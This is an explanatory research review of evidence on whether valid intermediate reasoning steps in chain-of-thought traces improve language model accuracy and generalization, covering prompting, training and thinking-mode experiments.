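# Evidence that valid intermediate reasoning steps improve accuracy and generalization in language models

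## What a valid reasoning step is, and why its importance is disputed

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Models answer hard questions better when they write out some working first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) called this working a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the final answer. It is also called a "reasoning trace", or just a "trace". When the team put eight short worked examples before each question, the largest models solved more than twice as many problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Newer "reasoning models" don't need these examples because their developers train them to write a trace, sometimes dozens of pages long, before every answer.

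Almost everyone agrees that traces raise accuracy, but researchers dispute whether the steps have to be right. A trace has content, meaning the facts and calculations about the problem, and form, meaning its layout, length, wording, and typical moves such as stopping to check. In some experiments, models did well with traces whose steps were false or belonged to another problem. Some researchers have concluded that traces help for reasons other than their content, which this report calls the content-irrelevance claim. If the claim is true, there is little point in paying people to check solutions line by line before training a model on them.

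### Four outcomes for one problem

Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. If they eat 35, how many are left? A model's reasoning trace for this problem can have four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid steps | 32 + 42 = 74; 74 − 35 = 39 | 39 |
| Right answer, invalid step | 42 − 32 = 10; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 | 39 |
| Wrong answer, mostly valid steps | 32 + 42 = 74; 74 − 35 = 41 | 41 |
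| Wrong throughout | 35 − 32 = 13; 13 + 42 = 65 | 65 |

The problem comes from *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022). For an experiment in that paper, Wang, Min and colleagues deliberately wrote the trace ending in 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 comes from neither the problem nor the earlier steps.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, define validity formally. A step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of statements and i is the statement inferred from them. A trace is connected if every statement in every s either comes from the problem or was inferred in an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each i logically follows from its s. By this definition, 45 − 6 = 39 fails because it is not connected, even though the subtraction is correct. The line 74 − 35 = 41 is connected but fails because the inference is false.

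The line 42 − 32 = 10 meets both criteria. Leah's sister does have ten more chocolates, but that fact doesn't help here. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) therefore lists utility, whether a step helps reach the correct answer, as a separate criterion from validity. It also has separate criteria for groundedness (whether the step fits the facts given in the question) and coherence (whether earlier steps have supplied what this one needs). From here on, a valid step is one that follows from the problem and from earlier steps, whether or not the final answer is right.

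Wei and colleagues read 100 traces that LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, wrote for GSM8K problems. Of the 50 with right answers, 48 were valid and two reached the answer by coincidence. Of the 50 with wrong answers, 46% were almost correct, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step, and 54% had major errors. A right answer is a much weaker sign of valid steps on harder problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics.

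A score that counts only final answers doesn't distinguish these cases, which is why Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, want evaluators to check the steps as well, for both validity and faithfulness. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A valid trace can be unfaithful. For example, a model might reach 39 by some internal shortcut and then write a flawless derivation that played no part in producing the answer. Most of the experiments on whether valid steps improve accuracy don't establish whether the traces are faithful.

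### Three explanations of why a trace might help

Written steps may help because they store intermediate results. A model processes all the text so far, including its own, before choosing each new token. Once it has written an intermediate result such as 74, it can subtract from that number instead of adding and subtracting in one go. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) offers some evidence from models' internal states during multi-step arithmetic. The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers that estimate a value from a model's internal state. The probes' accuracy for each variable rose a few tokens before its value appeared in the text, which suggests that the models worked out the values as they went along. This is consistent with the storage explanation but doesn't prove that later steps depend on the written numbers.

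Another possible explanation is that intermediate steps give the model more computation. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so if it answers at once, it can do only so many operations in sequence, however hard the question is. Each extra token adds another pass. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an idealised transformer, the standard design of language models, can simulate any t(n)-step computation by a Turing machine if it is given t(n) tokens of working on an input of length n. But in that argument the tokens also record the state of the computation, so the result gives at least as much support to the idea that steps help by storing intermediate results. If extra computation is enough by itself, filler tokens such as rows of dots should also help, and a 2024 study from New York University found that they sometimes can.

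The remaining explanation is that the form of a worked solution may itself trigger useful behaviors that the model learned in training. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, for example, attributed gains in accuracy to four such behaviors: verifying, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal.

These accounts predict different results when a researcher puts an error in the steps, for example by changing 74 to 84 in the chocolate trace, and lets the model continue.

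- If the trace stores results, the next line should read 84 − 35 = 49 and the answer should be wrong.
- If the trace only buys computation, the answer should still be 39, because the number of tokens has not changed.
- If form does the work, the answer should also survive, so long as the text still looks like a worked solution. Scrambling the order of the steps or cutting out the checks should do more damage than the false number.

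On a problem this easy, a model may be able to do the whole sum internally and ignore the incorrect 84, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence unless the problem is hard enough that the model needs the written working. A habit of checking can prompt valid reasoning but can't replace it, because the model catches the error only if it compares 84 with 32 + 42.

Early on, Wei and colleagues tried to separate some of these explanations using LaMDA and a larger Google model, PaLM. Prompting for a row of dots instead of reasoning gave about the same accuracy as prompting for the answer alone, as did prompting for the reasoning after the answer, when it could no longer affect the answer. Prompting for only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. These results suggested that the gains came from meaningful steps written before the answer, but did not show that the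 steps had to be true.

### How the doubt arose

Wang and colleagues tested that directly. They rewrote the reasoning in the worked examples that precede the question so that it no longer led to the answer, as in the chocolate trace with the stray 6, but kept the examples' final answers correct. On 800 GSM8K problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% when the examples contained no reasoning, 48.5% with valid reasoning and 39.5% with invalid reasoning.

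The paper describes the invalid examples as keeping 80 to 90% of the performance. They kept about 73% of the gain over the 15.4% baseline, which is still a large share. The loss was about the same for short and long problems.

Other kinds of damage lowered accuracy far more. When the team put the steps in an incoherent order, accuracy fell to 23.1%. When they replaced the reasoning with reasoning about something else (Patricia's hair instead of Leah's chocolates, with new numbers), it fell to 11.0%, below the score with no reasoning at all. In that condition, though, the example's answer also belonged to the other problem, so the prompt demonstrated answering a different question from the one asked. The model followed this pattern in 15 of the 20 outputs that the team read, writing irrelevant reasoning of its own.

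When the model got the right answer after seeing the invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid. Wang and colleagues concluded that models had already learned this sort of reasoning from their original training text, and that the examples mainly set the format. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can work without valid reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model can reach right answers without valid steps of its own.

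Critics objected that the tasks were few and fairly easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* by using BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because earlier models had done worse on them than the average human rater. They wrote three illogical examples per task. One explained that "not not True" evaluates to "not True" because English does not permit multiple negatives. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy was highest with valid examples, slightly lower with invalid ones, and lowest with examples that contained no reasoning. They also found unnoticed errors in the standard prompts for at least three of the tasks, including a line that gave (−61) × (−3) as 123. But they could afford to test only one model, OpenAI's Codex, and they scored only its final answers, so it remains unclear whether Codex, too, was reasoning correctly despite the invalid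 examples.

Bad examples turned out to matter more when the model did not already know the method. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, gave GPT-3.5 addition problems in base 9, which it could rarely do unaided. With no examples it scored 7.2%, and with three clean ones 46.4%. The team then spoiled the examples in different ways, always leaving some correct working in place:

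| Reasoning in the three examples | Accuracy on base-9 sums |
|---|---|
| Clean | 46.4% |
| Shuffled among the three examples | 34.5% |
| With true but irrelevant lines added | 32.1% |
| With inaccurate lines added | 13.1% |

At the highest rate of inaccurate lines, the score was 6.0%, worse than with no examples. Inaccurate lines probably did more harm than shuffling because shuffled reasoning still shows how to add in base 9, only for different numbers, whereas a false line makes the method itself wrong. Inaccurate lines were also more harmful in four of the five tasks overall. The exception was translating commands into longer action sequences, where GPT-3.5 scored under 10% with every type of example.

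### Training on traces, and the maze result

The strongest version of the claim that the content of reasoning steps doesn't matter comes from training experiments. Unlike prompting, training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate finished solutions by adjusting its parameters to make each token of the solution more likely, whether the step containing it is true or false. Training with an outcome reward uses solutions the model writes itself. A checker grades only the final answer, and training makes traces that ended correctly more likely. GRPO, a common method of this kind, samples several answers to one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting but not the content of the trace. Under this rule,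 a properly formatted trace that computes 45 − 6 = 39 earns full reward if 39 is the correct answer, even if nothing in the problem justifies subtracting 6 from 45.

Researchers then test the trained model on new problems. These are like the training problems in an in-distribution test, and differ from them in some planned way, such as by needing more steps, in an out-of-distribution test. Out-of-distribution tests are better for checking whether a model has learned a method or only what familiar solutions look like.

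In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log (or trace) of a search of that maze by A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and the correct path. For another model, the team swapped the logs so that each maze came with the log from a different maze. On mazes like those in training, the model trained with correct logs solved 79.9%, the model trained with swapped logs solved 83.3%, and a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%. The team trained a second pair of models on another kind of maze and tested them on unfamiliar cave-like ones. The model trained with correct logs solved 62.1%, and the one trained with swapped logs solved 95.4%. No model trained with swapped logs ever wrote a valid trace. The team concludes that, if the goal is performance, "enforcing trace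 semantics is unnecessary and potentially very misleading".

A result in their appendix suggests the opposite. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, correct logs led to better results than swapped ones on all five kinds of maze. On one unfamiliar kind, the scores were 99.3% with correct logs and 76.6% with swapped ones. On four of the five kinds, swapped logs led to worse results than no logs.

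### What the sceptics claim

*Beyond Semantics* came out of Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which has become the best-known source of scepticism about traces. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) set out the group's general view in *Position*. They object to calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking" because little evidence supports those words, which they say give users false confidence and send researchers after the wrong questions. They call the gain in accuracy "beyond dispute" and do not object to research into how the tokens help the model. They dispute that a person can learn from reading a trace whether, or why, the answer is right.

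In place of reasoning they suggest, as a speculation, that a trace is a prompt the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T there may be some additional text PA such that

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

This inequality can hold even if PA makes no sense to a human reader, though for many tasks the most effective PA might be a correct derivation.

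Evidence that traces are unreliable records of how a model reached its answer, such as right answers that follow invalid traces, does not establish that valid steps contribute nothing to accuracy. Kambhampati's group is sometimes careful to separate these two claims. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a study of school arithmetic that Kambhampati co-wrote, calls its conclusions "deliberately narrower" than the statement that chain of thought does not matter.

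The dispute has intensified as models have improved. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes both sides after an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. Kambhampati accepted the achievement but compared traces to mumbling to oneself to jog the memory, where the exact words barely matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model reasons as a human would and dismissed some of the critical papers because they relied on obsolete models. Settling the dispute requires an experiment that changes the reasoning steps and holds other things fixed. A correct proof is not enough, because both sides expect the answers to be right.

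### Where validity can be tested

Researchers can intervene in three places. One is the training examples, which they can damage, as in the maze study, to see what the model learns from them. The early prompting studies did a milder version of this. Researchers also need to check the traces the model then writes, because Wang and colleagues found that a model that has seen bad reasoning may still produce good reasoning.

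They can also change a step in the trace while the model is partway through a problem. This gives the most direct evidence about storage, since it shows whether later text depends on earlier text. How to interpret the result depends heavily on the details of the edit. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test on 500 GSM8K problems in which every step stays correct and only the closing statement of the answer changes, to a plausible wrong number. The calculation and the last line then disagree, so a model that simply copies the last line will look as if it had ignored the calculation.

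Finally, they can change the reward. Step-level supervision, also called process supervision, labels or scores each step, often using a process reward model, which is trained to grade steps. Comparing it with an outcome reward on the same problems shows whether rewarding valid steps produces more correct answers. For Leah's chocolates, a reliable process reward model would accept 32 + 42 = 74 and mark down 45 − 6 = 39, even though 39 is the correct answer.

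## Which tasks gained from prompted step-by-step answers: a survey of 110 papers

Damaging a model's reasoning is informative only on tasks where the reasoning helps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) identified those tasks by comparing how the same model did when asked to think step by step and when asked to answer immediately. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains, while responses took 20 to 80% longer. The older results are still the best baseline for the effect of written steps produced by prompting alone.

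### From 4,642 papers to 1,218 comparisons

The researchers started with all 4,642 papers from the 2024 conferences ICLR (machine learning), EACL and NAACL (both language processing). They searched the text for papers that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, which left 516. From these, they selected by hand the 110 that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without a chain of thought. They excluded models fine-tuned to write traces, models that process images, systems with external tools, and methods that query a model several times. If a paper reported several prompts, they used the best score with a chain of thought and the best score without one. This produced 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets, which they grouped by type of task into 14 categories, without considering the scores.

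Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph. The gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Average performance rose from 45.5 to 56.9 across these three categories and from 56.1 to 56.8 across all the others.

Researchers choose the tasks in their published comparisons and may be more likely to report a gain than a failure. The team therefore had good reason to also run its own tests, on 14 models and 20 datasets. It checked that models told to answer immediately did so, and found that their answers began within about the first 60 characters, which leaves little room for intermediate steps.

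| Type of task | Answering immediately | Step by step | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

The team uses "soft reasoning" to describe questions that rely on common sense and ordinary language but need more than a simple inference. Models had plenty of room to improve on these, so a ceiling on the scores doesn't explain the small gain. A ceiling may partly explain the result for knowledge and commonsense questions, especially if models had memorised answers to well-known tests during training. The team tried to limit that problem by including newer datasets and smaller models.

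The comparison also did not give both methods the same amount of computation. When OpenAI's GPT-4o solved GSM8K problems, its answer began at character 28 on average if it answered immediately and at character 1,035 if it reasoned first. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would equalize computation, for example by letting the model answer several differently worded prompts and combining the results. They therefore do not count the rise from 56.1 to 56.8 as a success for chain of thought.

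For mathematics, the mismatch means that extra computation could also explain the gain. But GPT-4o wrote just as much before answering CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.5%, while on GSM8K it rose from 58.8% to 95.8%. Extra text alone is evidently not enough to improve accuracy, although extra computation could still matter on the problems that need it.

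### Symbolic problems and the equals sign

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely agreed translation into a formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. In their notation, a function f turns the question q into a symbolic expression S = f(q), and a solver computes the answer, solve(S). Their simplest example is 12 × 4. The problem about Leah's chocolates would also qualify, with S = 32 + 42 − 35.

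Their example of a non-symbolic problem is a CommonsenseQA question about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. (The answer is a waterfall.) Someone could write down rules about cups and falling water, but there is no agreed way to do it. Many problems fall between symbolic and non-symbolic. In the murder mysteries of the MuSR dataset, the murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is simple logic, but working out from the story who had a motive takes common sense. GPT-4o's accuracy on these mysteries rose from 70.8% to 87.6% with written reasoning.

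MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to school mathematics, mixes symbolic and non-symbolic questions. To predict which questions would gain from step-by-step answers, the team trained a simple classifier on the wording of the questions and the models' output, which led the team to the equals sign. Only about 10% of MMLU questions had an equals sign in either the question or the output, but for most models these questions accounted for more than half of the total gain.

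The paper reports that questions with an equals sign supplied as much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step answers on MMLU. Across models, the share ranged from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. The 95% figure also describes a small gain, since Llama 3.1 70B, whose share was 94%, improved by only 1.9 points overall. GPT-4o's results are more typical and work out to gains of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest. On MMLU Pro, a harder version with far more calculation, the median share was 89%.

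Whether an output contains an equals sign depends partly on how the model answered the question, so the test identifies questions that models answered by calculating, whatever their subject. Business questions, for example, gained a lot on MMLU Pro because many of them involve sums of money.

### Separating the plan from the calculation

A worked solution does two jobs. It sets the problem up, which the team calls planning, and it works through to the answer, which they call execution. For Leah's chocolates, a plan could be a two-line Python program:

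`total = 32 + 42`
`left = total - 35`

This determines the answer completely, but neither 74 nor 39 appears in it. The team compared five ways of getting from question to answer:

1. The model answers immediately.
2. The model writes a plan and then answers immediately.
3. The model writes an ordinary chain of thought.
4. The model writes a plan and then works through it step by step.
5. The model writes a plan and an external program carries it out. For mathematics this was the Python interpreter, and for logic it was Z3, an automated theorem prover.

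They used GSM8K; GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers; and two sets of logic problems, ContextHub and FOLIO. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with the easier deductive problems standing for ContextHub:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
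| Chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then step by step | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Plan, then external solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

In mathematics, writing a plan before answering hardly helped unless the model also worked through the plan. Across the four models with detailed results, a plan alone changed GSM8K accuracy by between −1.9 and +6.5 points, while an ordinary chain of thought added between 44 and 66 points.

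A plan gives the model extra tokens, looks like part of a worked solution, and addresses the right problem, but it lacks the intermediate results. Without them, most of the gain disappeared, as the storage explanation predicts. This is evidence against the content-irrelevance claim, but a plan is usually shorter than a full solution, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out a benefit from the additional computation.

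The paper's conclusion that written reasoning mainly helps with execution is much better supported for arithmetic than for logical deduction. On the same ContextHub problems, GPT-4o Mini scored 44.3% with an immediate answer, 56.2% with a plan and 59.2% with a chain of thought, so most of its gain came from setting up the problem. On FOLIO, Llama 3.1 70B did as well with a plan and an immediate answer as with a full chain of thought.

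Comparing the models' results with and without an external solver shows how many answers they lost through faulty execution. On GSM8K-Hard, Llama 3.1 70B got 49.7% right when it carried out its plan itself and 68.0% when Python did so. On a substantial share of the problems, the model could set up the calculation but not carry it out correctly. The score with the solver also fell by 26 points from GSM8K to GSM8K-Hard, so large numbers can't be the only difficulty.

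The solver did not always give better results. On ordinary GSM8K the 70B model could already do the arithmetic, so Python did not help. On FOLIO, 16.7% of the model's plans failed to run, often because they broke the rules of the formal language, and the team replaced the missing answers with random guesses. A model can work from a plan with syntax errors that would stop a solver.

### Cases that test the explanation

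These results suggest that written steps help most when a model has to compute intermediate values and carry them forward. If so, problems with more dependent steps should gain more. Kurtulush (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, a small preregistered study of three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. As problems needed more steps in sequence, accuracy fell steadily when the models had to answer directly but hardly changed when they could write the steps out. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by an average of 60.6 points on GSM8K, 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on a set of school science questions. However, problems with more steps usually get longer traces, so extra computation could also explain the pattern.

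Sprague and colleagues list the ten largest gains reported in the literature outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic. Many of these still fit the explanation. The largest was on BIG-Bench Hard, which the team classed as a mixed dataset but which consists largely of algorithmic, arithmetic and logical problems. One of its tasks, Navigate, requires the model to count the steps taken in each direction, although it seems to be about space. The moral scenarios in MMLU require two separate judgments, so the model has to retain the first and combine it with the second.

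Written reasoning also helped models state how confident they were in an answer, and it helped on CommitmentBank, which tests whether a model can tell if a speaker is committed to the truth of something they mention. These gains are harder to explain because neither task has an obvious intermediate value to carry forward. A large gain on rating dialogues is hard to assess because the dataset is proprietary, and studies of automatic essay scoring found no such benefit.

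Exceptions are also rather easy to explain after the fact, since almost any two-part question can be described as carrying an intermediate result forward. A stricter test is whether tasks that clearly have intermediate results gain from step-by-step answers. MuSiQue, whose questions link several facts, does not. In a question like "What is the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin?", the model needs the country before it can name the capital. The 14 models averaged about 64% on MuSiQue when they answered immediately and 62% when they reasoned first. Sprague and colleagues suggest, in discussing a similar dataset, that the benefit is small if each step is simple to execute. Perhaps the models could make a few such links internally but could not do a long calculation that way.

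The scheduling puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, are another awkward case. The team classified them as soft reasoning, but their rules translate easily into logic, and solving them requires keeping track of a lot. Yet step-by-step answers raised average accuracy only from 25.9% to 28.0%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%.

A sample trace in the paper's appendix hints at why. In the problem, six of eight students must give reports over three days, and one rule bars Robert from speaking in the afternoon. Llama 3.1 70B considered a schedule that had Robert speaking on Monday afternoon, and wrote that it did not directly violate any condition. It then rejected the schedule because George was missing from Tuesday, although the rules don't require George to speak at all. It still reached the correct answer through these invalid steps. One trace can't explain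 an average, but this one suggests that to gain from intermediate steps, a model must be able to perform them reliably as well as need them.

### Tasks on which written reasoning lowered accuracy

If written steps only added computation, they should rarely do harm. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where they do. They adapted six tasks from psychology experiments in which people did worse after putting their thoughts into words, and asked whether the reason people did worse would also apply to a model. Human failures caused by limited working memory are a poor guide to a model that can reread its whole input, but failures that occur because words describe the material poorly may be a better one. The researchers expected three of the six tasks to cause models trouble.

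In one of these, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. The 4,400 problems came from 100 sets of rules. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Seven of the eight models tested both ways scored lower when they reasoned first, most of them by much less than GPT-4o. The largest reported drop, 36.3 points, is between GPT-4o answering immediately (94.0%) and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model (57.7%), on a subset of the problems. Because these are different models, that comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

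A formal system generates these strings, so a task's symbolic origin does not guarantee that step-by-step answers will help. Unlike with GSM8K, the model has not already learned the rules. It has to infer them before it can apply them, and a wrong inference can lead to wrong answers.

In another task, models had to match a photograph of a face to one of five candidates who all shared the same description, including age group, eye color and hair type, so describing the face in those terms could not distinguish them. With step-by-step answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. The other five models also did worse, though one of those drops could have been due to chance.

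The published version of the paper, by Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), reports mixed effects on the tasks where the team did not expect reasoning to cause harm. With reasoning, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% at spotting contradictions in one set of sentences. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at spotting contradictions without reasoning, got worse at it with reasoning. Most models became better at choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features. Reasoning did not significantly change how well models judged how far to fill a cup so that it would spill at a given tilt.

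The remaining task shows most clearly how a written step can hurt performance. The model sorted ten vehicles into two classes, learning after each guess whether it was right. It repeated the list in a new order each round, for up to 15 rounds, with all its earlier answers still in view. One feature predicted the class 80% of the time. In a sample list, most vehicles in one class had features suited to cold climates, such as driving on glaciers, but one vehicle in that class, with license plate D56KLM, drove in jungles. Each vehicle had a unique plate, so a model could classify them all correctly by looking up each plate's class from earlier rounds.

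GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to classify every vehicle correctly when it answered immediately, and 12.5 when it reasoned before each guess. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average rose from 2.3 to 6.4. With reasoning, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score that the climate rule alone would give. Liu and colleagues think reasoning led the model to rely on the general rule and neglect the correct answers already in its input. They did not edit the traces to check, but the plateau is hard to explain if the meaning of the text had no effect. If a trace concludes that D56KLM belongs with the warm-climate vehicles, that step is invalid because earlier feedback contradicts it, and a model that follows it will get the answer wrong.

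## Which tasks gain from the thinking modes of newer models

Many models newer than those in the 2024 survey have a thinking mode, in which they write a long trace before answering. Some let users turn this mode off, and many let them choose an effort level, which roughly controls the length of the trace. Comparing results across these settings shows whether thinking helps and whether more of it helps further.

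Thinking still greatly improves performance on hard puzzles and mathematics. It also makes some newer models much better at answering factual questions and judging other models' answers, though neither task looks much like calculation.

The benefit often comes from a small amount of thinking. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.4 shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the order of two people in the line. With lines of 4 to 1,024 people, its accuracy was 77.1% without thinking, 97.7% at low effort and 99.9% at high effort. With 2,048 people, low effort did not help (64.5%, against 67.0% without thinking), but high effort reached 94.0%. The longer test also presented the statements differently, so length may not be the only reason the results changed.

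This task allows a shortcut because the question is always about the people at the two ends of the line, and one statement about either of them is enough to answer it. The gain may therefore come from finding such a statement rather than from working through a long chain of steps.

### What "thinking off" means

A model with thinking off can still reason in its visible answer. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *OptimalThinkingBench* that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an average of 2,229 tokens per hard problem with thinking off and 14,035 with it on. That comparison is between a short chain of thought and a long one. The 2024 survey's own tests avoided this problem.

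Accuracy depends on the prompt even when a model answers immediately. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, told models to answer first and then justify the answer. Accuracy rose in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and test, although the justification came too late to affect the answer. On AMC 8, a school mathematics competition, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 28.7%. A difference of a few points between thinking and non-thinking modes could therefore come from the instructions.

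### Hard puzzles, and easy questions in 72 domains

Aggarwal and colleagues built two test sets. The easy one has 1,327 questions from 72 domains, including history and quantum physics, plus 133 simple mathematics problems. The hard one has 11 kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, plus competition mathematics from 2025.

| Model | Easy, off | Easy, on | Hard, off | Hard, on |
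|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% |

The way the team chose the questions exaggerates this contrast. They kept an easy general question only if Llama 4 Maverick gave the expected answer on all eight tries. From 100 kinds of puzzle, they kept only those on which Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat Qwen3-235B without it by more than 10 points. The results therefore show only that thinking adds little to easy questions in the 72 subjects, not to harder questions in them.

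All four thinking models in the table did slightly better on simple questions, although the researchers describe such models as writing hundreds of tokens on these questions without doing better. Qwen3-8B's error rate fell by more than half, but it used an average of 1,588 tokens on questions such as how many centimeters are in a one-meter rod.

Much of that text was unnecessary. When the team told Qwen3 models not to overthink, the models wrote 23% fewer thinking tokens on easy questions, and their average accuracy stayed at 96.7%. Superficial features of a question also affected the length of the trace. Each irrelevant option the team added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the trace by about 42 tokens.

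### More effort in the newest models

Researchers can't test every leading model with thinking on and off. Claude Opus 5.5 has no setting that turns thinking off, according to *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), so studies of it can only compare effort levels.

More effort often helps a lot on long tasks. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents (models that use tools over many steps) on business data workflows. Raising effort from low to extra-high increased Opus 5.5's score from 32.6 to 59.5 and GPT-6 Astra's from 33.3 to 51.8, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did best at medium effort. On the spatial puzzles of *TuringSpace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% at its lowest effort and 74.4% at its highest.

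Gains can also jump from one effort level to the next. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) includes 38 physics tasks on which a model gets a better score for giving a narrow range that contains the true value. Compared with its default setting, Opus 5.5 scored 2.9 times better at high effort and 28 times better at extra-high. Between those two levels, its median output grew from 5,100 to 47,000 tokens.

Models that use more thinking tokens than others don't always solve more tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in *TuringSpace*, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved only 32.0% of the tasks. Within one model, higher effort increases both the number of steps and the amount of computation, so the gains from higher effort don't show which of the two matters.

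### Questions of fact

In the 2024 survey, written reasoning helped only a little on knowledge questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found much larger gains for some newer models answering from memory. They tested the models on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, and FRAMES, whose questions often require combining several, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"

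| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |

For GPT-5, "off" is the minimal setting, at which it wrote no reasoning tokens, and "on" is low effort.

GPT-5's gain on FRAMES came partly from answering more questions. The prompt told it to answer only if it was sure, and it declined 75% of the questions with minimal thinking but only about 20% at low effort. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted also rose, from 58% to 81%.

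The paper's title refers to test-time scaling, which means giving a model more computation while it answers. In the main experiment, thinking was already on and Zhao and colleagues made 14 models think for longer, so the title does not contradict these results. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. On all the tests, o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost the same accuracy. Thinking can be very useful even if longer thinking is not. On FRAMES, GPT-5 got most of the benefit from an average of 675 tokens.

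Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the plateau. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model, T everything the model writes while working, and R̂ its final answer. If I(X; Y | c) is the information that Y carries about X, then

I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c).

A model that can't look anything up can't learn a fact by thinking about it. If all m possible answers are equally likely, this gives a lower limit on the error rate:

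P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m.

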